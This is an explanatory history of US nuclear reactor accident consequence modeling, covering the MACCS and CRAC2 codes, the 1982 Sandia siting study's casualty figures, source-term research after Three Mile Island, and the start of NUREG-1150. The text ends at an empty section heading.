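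Version 4 of MACCS added HYSPLIT, a National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration model, as an alternative to the straight-line plume. HYSPLIT tracks large numbers of particles through changing winds. It suits complicated terrain better but takes much more computing. Version 4 also added an economic model that estimates lost national output. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Sandia also improved the code for distances within about five football fields of the reactor, where it had not previously recommended using MACCS. Designers of small reactors need results at that range because they want to show that an accident would do little harm beyond the plant fence.

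MACCS version 5.1, released on 19 December 2025, lets users link uncertain inputs that tend to rise and fall together. It also lets them include the cost of waste from condemned property. Sandia National Laboratories released version 5.2.0 on 28 May 2026, and the code still includes the straight-line plume model.

### Who pays for the code and who may use it

The NRC has spent more than $50 million on MACCS, according to Sandia National Laboratories. The NRC uses it to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules, utilities use it in license applications, and the Department of Energy has used it in environmental reviews of sites such as the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. The department's list of approved safety software includes MACCS2 version 1.13.1, which Sandia no longer supports.

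In Chanin, Foster and colleagues' *MACCS version 1.5.11.1* (1993), Sandia's developers described MACCS as the only "public domain" code in the country with its range of features. Access is now more restricted. US users must register, and the NRC's *Obtaining the Codes* limits foreign users to organizations that belong to its severe accident research program or have a member's approval. The NRC's *Generic Non-Disclosure Agreement for a Computer Safety Code* treats the code as privileged information and forbids users to pass it on without permission. Users must also report any errors they find.

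### How well anyone has tested it

Several of the tests checked only whether the program solves its equations correctly. Dobbe, Carlson and colleagues (1990) found coding errors in version 1.5, which Sandia fixed before release, but did not judge whether the models were adequate. The University of New Mexico later checked MACCS2 against detailed hand calculations and found minor errors in the evacuation model.

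Such checks were worthwhile. Young and Chanin report that an error in one version of MACCS understated cancer deaths from the emergency phase by about 30 percent. Every version of MACCS also reported zero doses for the optional phase between the emergency and long-term phases. Few people used that option, and nobody noticed the error until after work on MACCS2 had begun.

Analysts also ran MACCS in an international comparison of consequence codes, which the Nuclear Energy Agency and the European Commission published in 1994. Agreement between the codes is limited evidence of their accuracy, because most of them did not model changes in wind direction and would share any resulting error. Measurements provide a better test, and Sandia has compared results from the HYSPLIT option with the cesium-137 deposited after the Fukushima accident. That comparison provides little evidence about the straight-line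 plume model used for most of the older results.

### The missing report on cleanup costs

Even a correctly coded program needs hundreds of inputs, and a dispute at Indian Point showed how poorly some of them were documented. In April 2007 Entergy, which by then owned the plant, applied to run both reactors for another 20 years. It had to compare the cost of possible safety upgrades with the accident harm they would prevent. The value of an upgrade is roughly the reduction in accident frequency multiplied by the monetary harm of an accident and the years of operation left. Cleanup is part of that harm, so underestimating its cost makes upgrades look less worthwhile than they are.

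New York State challenged Entergy's figures for the cost and duration of decontamination, which Entergy had taken from a sample problem supplied with MACCS2. The state argued that the figures did not suit the New York City area and did not reflect experience after Fukushima. Raising the decontamination cost does not raise the total cost in proportion, because the code treats property as condemned once cleaning it would cost more than it is worth. A longer cleanup, however, keeps people and businesses out for longer.

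The state's team traced the cost figures to an unpublished 1984 report. *Indian Point and a Victory for Sound Science at the NRC* (Lyman 2016) reports that neither Entergy nor the NRC staff could find that report or supply another basis for the figures, although all other applicants for license renewal had used them, adjusted for inflation. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the plant, but the NRC's commissioners decided the case in the state's favor.

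A licensing board had sided with Entergy in November 2013. The NRC staff defended the inputs, partly because NUREG-1150 had used them. One of the staff's witnesses was the Sandia researcher who led MACCS2 development for the NRC. The commissioners reversed the board on 4 May 2016, according to the NRC's *Commission Orders for 2016*. They wrote that the board's decision contained "obvious material factual errors" (quoted in Long Island Exchange's *A.G. Schneiderman Applauds Major Decision By Federal NRC Commissioners To Require Re-Analysis*). They ordered new calculations to show how the results changed with different cleanup costs and times.

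Entergy had decided to close the plant early by the time it submitted revised calculations in 2017, so it assumed only 10 or 11 more years of operation. None of the alternative inputs made any further upgrade worth its cost. However, halving the remaining years roughly halves an upgrade's benefit, so the same inputs might have justified more upgrades over the full 20 years. The NRC does not require owners to make these upgrades even when the benefits exceed the costs.

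Bixler, Compton and colleagues later compiled and updated the technical basis for MACCS inputs in a report for the NRC. They wrote that inputs for regulatory use need a "defensible and transparent" basis.

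## The 1982 siting study and its casualty figures

Sandia ran CRAC2 for 91 reactor sites to help the NRC write new rules on where utilities could build reactors. On 1 November 1982 a congressional subcommittee and the Washington Post published the highest figures from these runs, including 100,000 early deaths from an accident at the Salem plant in New Jersey. Sandia had left those figures out of its report because it thought them too improbable to matter.

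### What the NRC asked for

A 1979 NRC report called for more remote sites, and in 1980 Congress called for a revised siting policy. That July the NRC announced that it would write new rules, and it hired Sandia to supply the technical basis. Because the rules were to apply to any plant design, the NRC staff defined five standard radioactive releases, called siting source terms (SST1 to SST5), to represent the full range of serious accidents.

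| Release | What happens | Share of the core's iodine released | Typical probability per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST1 | The core melts, all safety systems fail and the containment is breached | 45% | 1 in 100,000 |
| SST2 | The core melts and the containment fails to close, but sprays or similar systems still work | 0.3% | 1 in 50,000 |
| SST3 | The core melts through the containment floor | 0.02% | 1 in 10,000 |
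| SST4 | Modest core damage; the containment works imperfectly | 0.00001% | not given |
| SST5 | Limited core damage; the containment works | 0.000001% | not given |

*Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development* (Aldrich, Sprung and colleagues, 1982) modeled the same hypothetical 1,120-megawatt reactor at every US site with a reactor that was running or had a construction permit. The real reactors ranged from 50 to 1,285 megawatts. Because the reactor and the set of releases were the same everywhere, any difference in the results had to come from the site. The team took populations from the 1970 census, wind directions from each site's own records, and other weather data from 29 weather stations. In most runs, people within 10 miles of the plant evacuated with the same delays and speed that Jow and colleagues later used in their MACCS test for Indian Point.

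Only SST1 caused many early deaths. For that release, the average number of early deaths varied by a factor of about 1,000 from site to site. The choice of weather record mattered much less. When the team applied the records from all 29 stations to a densely populated site, the highest average was only twice the lowest. In 99 percent of cases the early deaths occurred within about 15 miles of the reactor, and none occurred beyond 25 miles. For siting rules, the main factor in early deaths was therefore how many people lived fairly close to the plant.

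The results also depended heavily on the size of the release. Early deaths occur only above a threshold dose, so cutting the SST1 release to a tenth reduced their average number about a hundredfold. Cutting only the cesium to a tenth shrank the area people had to abandon by 85 percent but lowered cancer deaths by 25 percent, because the code assumes that people stay off badly contaminated land.

### How the figures became public

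For each site, CRAC2 prints the mean result over all the weather it has sampled and the peak, which is the highest single result. Sandia gave the NRC microfiche copies of this raw output in 1981. Sandia's report lists the mean for every site and includes curves showing the spread of outcomes, but does not list the peaks.

A subcommittee of the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs published the casualty figures. The full committee's chairman, Morris Udall, had earlier questioned the Reactor Safety Study. Science News' *Markey Elects to Release Reactor Risks* (1982) attributes the release to the subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey of Massachusetts. The table below gives some of the figures as the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, reproduces them in *Impact of a Meltdown at Nuclear Plant*.

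| Reactor | Peak early deaths | Peak early injuries | Peak cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salem 1, New Jersey | 100,000 | 70,000 | 40,000 |
| Limerick 1, Pennsylvania | 74,000 | 610,000 | 34,000 |
| Peach Bottom 2, Pennsylvania | 72,000 | 45,000 | 37,000 |
| Indian Point 3, New York | 50,000 | 167,000 | 14,000 |
| Surry 1, Virginia | 31,000 | 36,000 | 23,000 |
| Vogtle 1, Georgia | 200 | 39,000 | 4,000 |

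Each number is the worst result the code found across combinations of roughly 100 weather samples and the possible wind directions, assuming an SST1 release has already happened. The peak for early deaths usually comes from rain over a city. CRAC2 finds the peak for each kind of harm separately, so the figures in a row may not describe a single accident. The published list also gives different figures for reactors of different sizes at the same site and marks some entries "scaled", so the results were apparently adjusted for reactor size.

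An accident worse than the peak is also physically possible. NIRS points out that the code used only one year of weather and did not model how often it rains more than 30 miles from the plant. A different year or a larger sample could produce a higher peak.

The newspaper's table also put the cost of an accident at Indian Point 3 at about $300 billion. Sandia National Laboratories' *Comments on Washington Post/Wire Service Reports* (1982), a letter to the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, explained that this figure came from a different draft report and was an intermediate step in calculating the expected cost of accidents over the plant's remaining 34 years, not the cost of one accident. Multiplying it by the frequency of the release, one in 100,000 a year, completes the calculation and gives an expected cost of about $3 million. If the $300 billion was the cost of one accident multiplied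 by 34 years, with no discounting of future losses, that accident would cost about $9 billion.

### Mean and peak at Allens Creek

The NRC staff showed the commissioners one page of the raw output, for Allens Creek, a Texas site where the planned reactor was never built. For an SST1 release there, the study calculated a mean of 31 early deaths and a peak of 7,410, about 240 times the mean.

The same page gives an 11 percent chance that an SST1 release would cause any early deaths. The mean of 31 includes the 89 percent of cases with no early deaths; in the remaining cases, the average is about 270. The peak of 7,410 deaths had a probability of 2.45 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 41,000, so it contributes about 0.18 deaths to the mean, less than 1 percent of the total.

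Sandia National Laboratories told Palladino that peaks contribute almost nothing to the total risk, which is correct at Allens Creek. But the mean of about 31 early deaths would also be misleading on its own, because an accident would usually cause no early deaths and occasionally cause hundreds or thousands.

### One in a billion

The NRC staff briefed the commissioners on 10 November and estimated the probability of a peak by multiplying four numbers:

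- the chance of a large core melt, 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year;
- the chance of an SST1 release if the core melts, 10⁻¹;
- the chance that such a release causes any early death, 10⁻¹;
- the chance of the worst combination of weather and population if it does, 10⁻³.

The product is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion per reactor-year. In its letter, Sandia compared a billion years to a fifth of the age of the earth. For 100 reactors, the chance that one would have its peak accident in a given year is one in 10 million. The Allens Creek peak, at about one in 4 billion per reactor-year, was less likely than the staff's typical case.

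The first two of these four numbers were much less certain than the last two. They come from risk assessments of plants, while CRAC2 calculated the last two from weather records and the census. The staff said that studies of operating experience supported the first two "reasonably well", but Minarick and Kukielka's disputed rate of severe core damage, published five months earlier, was 17 to 45 times the 10⁻⁴ used in the multiplication. Not every severely damaged core melts completely, but the NRC's own estimate for Indian Point 2 was one core melt in 1,000 reactor-years, which is ten times 10⁻⁴.

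The peaks would be very unlikely even if these doubts were justified. If a core melted once in 1,000 reactor-years and every melt caused an SST1 release, the probability of a peak would be 10⁻³ × 1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, or one in 10 million per reactor-year. Both that probability and the average harm would be 100 times higher than under the NRC's assumptions. At Allens Creek, the average would rise from one early death in about 3,300 reactor-years to one in about 33. Anyone who distrusted the NRC's probabilities therefore had more reason to worry about the ordinary SST1 accident than about the peak.

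### The dispute over the figures

The NRC and Sandia National Laboratories argued that the newspaper had taken numbers from a sensitivity study, which tests how much the results change when the inputs change, and presented them as forecasts. Sandia wrote that the peaks had "no practical significance". It also thought SST1 might be too large by a factor of ten or more, because the calculations left out ways radioactive material could be trapped inside the plant. Researchers were still working on that question in 1982.

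In its briefing, the staff summarized critics' concerns that the new estimates greatly exceeded those of the Reactor Safety Study, that nobody could be sure the probabilities were so low, and that the NRC was not being honest about the worst case. James MacKenzie, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had made the second point to Education Week (1982) that April. "Nobody knows the likelihood of a serious nuclear accident," he said. He accepted that models could estimate the health effects of a given malfunction, but not its likelihood.

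The staff had a fairly good answer to the charge of concealment. It listed a 1978 Sandia report, the Zion study and 20 environmental impact statements that contained similar extremes. The highest figure in the NRC's December 1980 letter to the Senate, 50,000 early deaths, also matches the 1982 table's figure for Indian Point 3. But few members of the public would have found these documents, and Sandia's decision not to list the peaks made it easy to suspect that it was hiding them.

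The staff's answer on probability was weaker. They said that the exact figure was uncertain but that it was "beyond reasonable dispute" that it was very low. That was true of the peaks, but it did not cover large accidents that fall short of them. The 1980 letter had estimated that those accidents could cause up to 5,000 early deaths and had a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, a thousand times that of a peak.

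Sandia insisted that nobody should use the results to judge the risk or consequences of accidents at actual plants, since the reactor was imaginary and the releases were standard ones. Yet the NRC staff told the commissioners that the results gave "further assurance" that existing siting policy was acceptable. That is hard to reconcile with Sandia's warning, which applies as much to showing that a site is safe as to showing that it is dangerous.

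The NRC itself eventually released the raw output on 15 November 1982, when Robert Bernero, head of its risk analysis division, sent the microfiche to the agency's public document room. In *Transmittal of Information on Sandia National Labs' Siting Guidance Study* (Bernero, 1982), he warned that only analysts experienced with CRAC2 should use it. When Sandia's report came out in December, he wrote in its foreword that the results "do not represent nuclear power risk" and that anyone quoting them should also give the probabilities and assumptions.

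### Siting rules and the later life of the table

After the study, the NRC did not revise its siting rules until 1996. Its staff had already put off action because it expected research to show smaller releases, and in November 1982 it recommended waiting for the results, due in 1983. Smaller releases would weaken the case for remote sites because, in Aldrich and colleagues' calculations, a release one-tenth the size of SST1 caused early deaths only within about five miles of the plant.

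SST1 stayed in official use as the worst class of accident. *Socioeconomic Consequences of Nuclear Reactor Accidents* (Tawil, Callaway and colleagues, 1984) used it to examine how such an accident would affect businesses, families and local government. The study estimated the release at roughly a million times that of Three Mile Island and called its likelihood "extremely remote".

Critics continued to cite the peak figures. David Lochbaum, the nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, printed them for 18 plants in the group's report *Failing the Grade* (2000), under the heading "Early Fatalities" and without the word "peak". He wrote that an accident could kill more people than the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the Salem and Limerick peaks do exceed the 70,000 deaths he gives for that bomb. He also wrote, incorrectly, that Sandia had estimated hundreds to thousands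 of immediate deaths "in all cases". By the NRC's typical figure, nine out of ten SST1 releases would cause no early deaths.

Lochbaum had a stronger case against the probabilities. The owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania had calculated that the backup system for shutting down its reactors would fail once in 16,666 attempts. If that were true of all 35 boiling water reactors in the country, routine tests would find a failure once in 40 to 119 years. Lochbaum found three reports of disabled systems between December 1996 and August 1998. One came from Susquehanna, and another from the Big Rock Point plant in Michigan, where the system had been useless for at least 13 years. These reports are good evidence that the owner's figure was too optimistic for the industry as a whole, though they concern only one of the many systems that determine how often a core melts.

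He also explained that the old table was still in use because most plant owners had stopped at Level 2 of a risk assessment, without estimating the harm to people, and nobody had updated the 1982 figures plant by plant. Sandia used the 1970 census for those figures, though he believed they were based on the 1980 population and NIRS dates the population data to 1982.

Copies of the table also contain errors. The NIRS version puts the property damage from an accident at the Callaway plant in Missouri at "$110,000 Billion". It gives 1,900 peak early deaths for the first reactor at Arkansas Nuclear One, while a copy from CCNR, a Canadian anti-nuclear group, gives 1,190. Both groups cite the Reactor Safety Study's finding that different criteria for collecting data would make the estimates three to four times higher. NIRS applies this increase only to early deaths, but CCNR applies it to every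 figure in the table and prints the higher numbers in brackets next to Sandia's.

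## Reassessing how much radioactivity would escape, 1980 to 1995

The research that the NRC expected to show releases smaller than SST1 had started with a puzzle at Three Mile Island. The reactor's core held comparable amounts of xenon-133 and iodine-131, but 100,000 to a million times as much xenon escaped to the environment. The xenon release was between 2.4 and 13 million curies, while the iodine release was only 13 to 18 curies. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.)

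Regulators worried about iodine more than any other substance, because it evaporates easily and the body concentrates it in the thyroid gland. Under rules dating from 1962, they assumed that a melting core would release into the containment half of its iodine, all of its noble gases, such as xenon, and 1 percent of everything else. The NRC also assumed that 91 percent of the iodine in the containment would be elemental iodine (I₂), a volatile form that can leak out with the air.

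### The letter of August 1980

Three scientists who had worked on the presidential inquiry into the accident told the NRC that these rules assumed the wrong chemistry. They were W. R. Stratton of Los Alamos and A. P. Malinauskas and D. O. Campbell of Oak Ridge. Felton (1981), a set of documents that the NRC gave to a law firm, contains their letter of 14 August 1980 and the minutes of a meeting about it.

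The three believed that iodine leaves the fuel already combined with cesium, which is about ten times as abundant there. The resulting salt, cesium iodide, condenses on metal surfaces cooler than about 400 to 500°C. When it meets water or wet steam, it dissolves into iodide ions, which do not evaporate. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it stays a gas and leaks out.

Their best evidence came from heating used fuel from two power plants to as much as 1,600°C. The iodine settled beside the cesium in parts of a tube that were between 200 and 900°C, where elemental iodine would have remained a vapor. Little iodine had escaped from several earlier accidents in water-filled reactors, but the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, in a reactor cooled by air, released 20,000 curies. Some experiments in the 1960s had found elemental iodine in steam, which counted against the theory. Malinauskas suggested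 that air had leaked into the apparatus, or that cesium had reacted with its quartz parts and freed the iodine. Both explanations were plausible, but nobody had yet repeated the experiments to test them.

The letter's claim applied only if water was present, the containment stayed reasonably intact and conditions were not oxidizing, since oxidation turns iodide back into volatile iodine. At a meeting with about 40 NRC staff in October 1980, Malinauskas said the conclusions did not cover fission products released into air, and Stratton said they were meant for accidents in which the containment holds. In the Reactor Safety Study, however, the accidents projected to kill many people were those in which the containment failed or the radioactivity bypassed it, so the letter alone could not show that such a disaster would be any smaller.

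Campbell's figures suggest that chemical form only partly explained why so little iodine escaped at Three Mile Island. He estimated that even elemental iodine would be 50,000 times as concentrated in the water there as in the air above it. In a building with about 50 times as much gas as water, that would leave 50/50,000, or 0.1 percent, of the iodine in the air. The measured share was 0.007 percent. Cesium iodide could therefore account for a further reduction by a factor of about 14, but the water and the intact building were mainly responsible for keeping the iodine from escaping.

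The NRC staff replied that the 1962 assumptions were deliberately pessimistic and never meant to be realistic. The three scientists agreed that the assumptions were pessimistic, but argued in the letter that assuming the wrong chemical form was an error rather than caution, because engineers designed filters and sprays to catch that form. They also asked the NRC to reconsider its evacuation requirements, since the risk from iodine might be lower "by orders of magnitude".

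### From chemistry to particles

The NRC staff and its contractors responded in March 1981 with a draft review of the evidence, *Technical Bases for Estimating Fission Product Behavior During LWR Accidents*, usually called NUREG-0772. (An LWR, or light-water reactor, is cooled by ordinary water.) Stratton congratulated the review's managers on the first comprehensive study of iodine and cesium chemistry in such accidents, but told them he disagreed with one of the main conclusions.

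He was particularly unhappy with the reviewers' assumption that molten fuel gives off fine particles, that cesium iodide condenses on them, and that they drift through the plant much as a noble gas would. If so, large amounts of iodine could escape even if it were not volatile. The size of the release would then depend on how many particles formed and how quickly they settled, neither of which could be worked out from iodine chemistry.

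Malinauskas called this a "mythical aerosol" and accused the draft's writers of bias. He also asked why they had concentrated on meltdowns. He thought emergency planners should prepare for less severe and more likely accidents, in which the chemical form of iodine mattered most. His point about planning was reasonable, but it did not help in estimating the total risk, most of which came from meltdowns.

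His comments accompany a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Comments on Fission Product Behavior During LWR Accidents* (1981). The committee thought the draft summarized current knowledge well but did not yet justify changing the rules. It noted that the writers had extrapolated from laboratory experiments to full-sized plants, and it wanted research on more than iodine and cesium. It also advised the NRC to delay a companion report on what the findings meant for regulation.

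### Calculating one accident at a time

The NRC next paid Battelle's laboratories in Columbus, Ohio, to calculate the releases from particular accidents at particular types of plant. Analysts call this a mechanistic calculation. They choose a sequence of failures, then work out how the core heats up and melts, how much of each element leaves the fuel, how much sticks inside the reactor's piping, and how much settles in the containment before it fails. Each step uses temperatures, pressures, chemical conditions and particle sizes from the one before, so an early error affects all the later steps.

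The resulting drafts are known as BMI-2104. *Radionuclide Release Under Specific LWR Accident Conditions* (Gieseke, Cybulskis and colleagues, 1983) began with a pressurized water reactor in a large containment. In 1984 Gieseke and colleagues issued a volume on a boiling water reactor with the small containment called Mark I and another with new calculations for Surry.

Sandia meanwhile set up a working group to list the uncertainties about severe accidents. *Identification of Severe Accident Uncertainties* (Rivard, Behr and colleagues, 1984) covered uncertainties from how a core collapses to how particles leave the building, and mapped how some of them affected others. The group did not try to quantify the effects, but described doing so as a necessary second step.

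The computer programs and their users added to the uncertainty in the physics. *Radionuclide releases from severe accidents at nuclear power plants*, Levi's 1985 article in Physics Today, describes a comparison of computer results with a test. Different programs gave markedly different answers from the same input, and so did the same program when run by different users.

The nuclear industry funded its own study, the Industry Degraded Core Rulemaking Program (IDCOR), which developed new models and computer codes. In November 1984 its analysts concluded that releases were likely to be much lower than earlier studies had calculated, and that existing plants needed no major changes in design or operation. The industry had a financial interest in that conclusion because it would have had to pay for any such changes.

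### Why releases might be smaller

In September 1984 an American Nuclear Society committee chaired by Stratton went further, saying there was ample basis for cutting the Reactor Safety Study's release estimates by more than a factor of ten, and in some cases by several factors of ten.

The NRC had also asked the American Physical Society for an independent review in 1983. The society's study group, led by Richard Wilson of Harvard, agreed in its February 1985 report that many accidents would release much less radioactivity than the Reactor Safety Study had calculated. Both societies gave the same three reasons.

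Calculations and tests on scale models suggested that containment buildings could withstand about 2.5 to 4 times their design pressure. Wilson's group expected that most containment failures would happen after tens of hours, through leaking seals, cracks in the liner or a hole melted in the floor. It also thought that molten fuel falling into water was very unlikely to cause a steam explosion large enough to break the building.

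The delay matters because particles settle. Suppose half of the airborne particles settle every two hours. If the containment fails after two hours, half of the original particles are still airborne. If it fails after 20 hours, only (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent, remain in the air.

Wilson conceded that his group was relying on strength that engineers had added as a safety margin. Plant owners had tested each building at only 1.15 times its design pressure. He believed that measurements from those tests would reveal a weak structure, but his group had not examined the quality of construction.

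Chemistry was another reason. The Reactor Safety Study had treated iodine, cesium and tellurium as volatile elements. By 1985 researchers expected iodine to form cesium iodide, most of the remaining cesium to form a hydroxide that sticks to metal, and tellurium to combine with zirconium or steel.

The remaining reason was that earlier analysts had overlooked places where radioactive material could be trapped, such as auxiliary buildings and pools of water. The Three Mile Island accident supported this. *Reassessing releases*, a 1985 article by Rosen and Jankowski for the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that more than 20 percent of the iodine and more than half the cesium left the reactor's cooling system. Most of this material ended up in the flooded basement.

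### Why some might not be

Wilson's group nevertheless wrote that "it is impossible to make the sweeping generalization" that every accident at every plant would release only a small fraction of the core's radioactivity. The group worried most about what happens when a molten core reaches concrete.

In one sequence, a plant loses all power and its cooling water, and the core melts through the bottom of the reactor vessel. The sudden drop in pressure releases water from emergency tanks, which cools the melt until the water boils away. The core then melts again and eats into the concrete floor, which gives off steam and carbon dioxide. These gases bubble through the melt and carry material into the air. Metals in the melt can turn the gases into hydrogen and carbon monoxide, which may convert lanthanum and similar elements into forms that evaporate more easily. If the containment fails at that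 point, elements that analysts had expected to stay in the melt could escape.

According to Levi, releasing as little as 0.1 percent of a core's lanthanum would give someone five miles downwind the same whole-body dose as releasing 4 percent of its iodine. If a better understanding of the chemistry cut the estimated iodine release from 4 percent to 0.4 percent, but the core also released 0.1 percent of its lanthanum, the combined dose from the two elements would be 10 percent higher than the original dose from iodine.

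Stratton replied that the melt would have to get hotter than he thought likely, and that other particles in the air would collect the lanthanum and carry it to the floor. Wilson's group called the calculations preliminary and asked for experiments.

The group also doubted that settled material would always stay where it landed. Radioactive decay can heat deposits until they evaporate again, and the rush of gas when a containment bursts can stir particles back into the air. The directors of the IDCOR study, Tony Buhl and Mario Fontana, said their analysts had found that resuspension was not a problem.

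In other accidents the radioactivity bypasses the containment building, so it makes little difference how long the building holds. One example was the two-valve failure that the Reactor Safety Study identified at Surry. Another was the rupture of the thin tubes that separate reactor water from the steam system. Steve Sholly of the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted more attention to this because such tubes had already failed in operating plants. The Nuclear Society's committee answered only part of the concern about bypass accidents. It calculated that a leak through an opening of about one square foot would release much less radioactivity than analysts had predicted ten years earlier.

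Small containments also weakened the case for a general reduction in release estimates. The pool in a Mark I containment condenses steam, but hydrogen and the gases given off by concrete can still raise the pressure. The steel shell might also fail where molten fuel touches it. Three reactors with Mark I containments melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

The two societies' conclusions conflicted less than they seemed to, because one was about accidents in general and the other was about every accident. Suppose ten accidents are equally likely and release equal amounts of radioactivity, and new research cuts the estimates for nine of them to a hundredth of their former size. The average release falls only to about a ninth of its former size, and the unchanged accident accounts for more than 90 percent of it. The Nuclear Society's committee expected better data to lower the estimates further.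 The evidence in 1985 supported that expectation for many accidents, but it was weakest for core-concrete reactions and bypass accidents, which could account for most of the remaining risk.

### The NRC's reassessment and Chernobyl

The NRC staff's *Reassessment of the technical bases for estimating source terms* (NUREG-0956, 1986) described the new methods as a major advance and recommended a linked set of computer codes, the Source Term Code Package. The Department of Energy had complained that the draft gave too little credit to others' progress.

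The reactor safeguards committee made different complaints in *ACRS Comments on NUREG-0956* (1986). The staff had described the uncertainties only in words, and users of the codes had to make choices that significantly changed the results. The research had initially aimed to find a single source term that would fit most reactors, but the staff now hinted that this might be impossible. Rosen and Jankowski had already concluded that no single table of numbers would suffice. The committee also found it remarkable that nobody had made a serious effort to model the Three Mile Island accident, which had prompted the inquiry seven years earlier.

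In its summary of *Radionuclide release from severe accidents at nuclear power plants*, the Physical Society group described its subject as accidents "more severe than any that has yet taken place". On 26 April 1986, fourteen months after the group reported, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Hohenemser and Renn estimated that the reactor released as much cesium-137 as the fallout from several dozen Hiroshima bombs.

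The Chernobyl accident fell outside the limits that Stratton and his colleagues had stated in their 1980 letter, so it did not refute the letter. The reactor had no containment building of the US kind, and its graphite core burned in open air. The accident did show that a large release was physically possible without those protections. In *Section 5. Chernobyl Issues*, the NRC's staff concluded that the rules on US reactor design and operation needed no immediate changes.

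### The ten-mile zone

Since 1980 the NRC had required evacuation plans for the area within about ten miles of each large plant, and lower estimates of the releases would be an argument for a smaller zone. In 1985 Robert Bernero of the NRC told Levi that a cautious reanalysis might reduce the radius to five or six miles. The size of the zone mattered a great deal at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, where local officials believed a safe evacuation was impossible.

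Some members of the public suspected that this was the purpose of the research. Commenting on the draft of NUREG-0956, Marvin Lewis (1986), a Philadelphia resident, predicted that it would justify skipping safety improvements and cutting the emergency planning zone from ten miles to two or less. He compared the industry to a steamship that had run out of fuel and was burning its lifeboats. Parts of his argument were weak. For example, he thought hydrogen would free iodine from cesium iodide, but hydrogen tends to keep iodine in its less volatile form. He also quoted the Battelle study's admission that burning hydrogen might release iodine from airborne particles and that its analysts had not calculated the effect.

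Chernobyl made a smaller emergency planning zone harder to justify. The NRC's *Task CH4*, a follow-up to the accident, records that the Soviet authorities evacuated about 135,000 people, and it required the staff to reexamine the size of the US zones. The NRC kept the ten-mile zone. Shoreham's owner agreed in 1989 to close the plant, which had never operated commercially. In 2023 the NRC adopted a separate rule that lets owners of small modular reactors and other new designs base the zone on calculated doses, so a smaller estimated release can lead directly to a smaller zone.

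### Replacing the 1962 assumptions

The NRC published an alternative to the 1962 source term in February 1995. *Accident Source Terms for Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants* (Soffer, Burson and colleagues, 1995), usually called NUREG-1465, gave more realistic estimates of what a melting core releases, in what chemical form and when. The NRC meant these estimates for future reactors, but owners of existing plants could apply to use them.

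Both the old and new source terms describe what enters the containment. The licensing calculation then assumes that the building stays intact and leaks at its maximum permitted rate, whereas Wilson's group had studied releases through a failed containment. For an intact containment, the new source term largely reflects the 1980 letter. It treats 95 percent of the iodine as particles instead of vapor, and the release takes about two hours instead of happening all at once.

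In 1999 the NRC added a rule, section 50.67 of its regulations, that set out how existing plants could switch to the new release estimates. Because these were more realistic, owners who switched could relax requirements such as how fast equipment must start or how tightly some systems must control leaks. The evacuation zones had remained in place, but lower estimates did allow less demanding safety requirements elsewhere, as Lewis had feared. Whether that made a plant less safe depended on whether the new estimates were right.

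Sandia found a mistake in the NRC's guidance on calculating one kind of leak. In a boiling water reactor, steam pipes run from the reactor vessel out through the containment, and valves close them in an accident. The guidance let owners calculate leakage through these valves from the concentration of radioactive particles in the containment air. But the pipes start in the vessel, and Sandia calculated in 2008 that the concentration there is much higher during the first two hours. The NRC drafted a correction in 2009 but had not adopted it by 2020.

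That year Magnuson (2020), in *Petition to Amend 10 CFR 50.67, Accident Source Term*, asked the agency to write Sandia's methods into the rule. Magnuson was an emergency planning specialist at the utility Exelon and a former reactor operator, but he petitioned as a private citizen. He argued that plants had underestimated accident doses for more than 25 years and that many probably did not comply with the rules. Sandia's finding is good evidence of an error in the treatment of leaking steam valves, but it covers one escape route in one type of reactor and does not show that plants in general were badly designed. The NRC issued a revised guide in 2023.

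## NUREG-1150, 1983 to 1991

Because releases depended heavily on the type of containment, the NRC decided to recalculate the whole risk for several different plants. The project grew out of a research program the agency had planned in January 1983 in response to the inquiries into Three Mile Island.

The NRC had other reasons to replace the Reactor Safety Study. It no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, and it needed better estimates to compare with the quantitative health objectives it adopted in 1986, which were numerical benchmarks for acceptable risk to people living near a plant. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, also lists a numerical estimate of the uncertainty among its aims. Critics had found the 1975 study's treatment of uncertainty inadequate.

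Sandia led the analysis and did the largest share of it. The analysis again covered Surry and Peach Bottom, the two plants studied in 1975, and added three with other kinds of containment. Sequoyah, in Tennessee, uses beds of ice to condense escaping steam. Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, is a boiling water reactor with a newer containment called Mark III. Zion has a large, dry containment. Brookhaven and the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory analyzed Zion by updating the owner's 1981 study.

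### Two drafts and a special committee

The first draft, published in February 1987, drew about 800 pages of public comments and three formal reviews. A panel led by William Kastenberg of the University of California, Los Angeles, found that the draft left out many key assumptions or made them hard to find. It also complained that a rushed schedule had forced shortcuts, that the analysts had relied on new, largely unvalidated computer programs, and that the polling of experts was "seriously flawed". The draft gave its risk results only as ranges, without means or medians.

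The laboratories redid much of the analysis, including all the polling of experts, and the NRC issued a second draft in June 1989. The main danger at the pressurized water reactors was now mostly accidents that bypass the containment. In the first draft it had been early failure of the containment, caused by burning hydrogen or by molten fuel spraying out of the reactor vessel under pressure and heating the air. The analysts now thought that the pressure in the vessel would probably fall before the fuel melted through, that the spray would do less damage, and that the containment buildings were stronger than they had assumed. These were mostly changes in the analysts' judgment rather than in the plants. An American Nuclear Society committee called the first draft obsolete, and the NRC agreed that nobody should use its results.

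The NRC then appointed a special committee to review the second draft. Taylor (1990) sent the committee's findings to the commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*. The chairman, Herbert Kouts, had served on the Lewis committee. The members included Kastenberg and Norman Rasmussen, who had led the Reactor Safety Study, the predecessor to NUREG-1150.

### From damaged core to deaths

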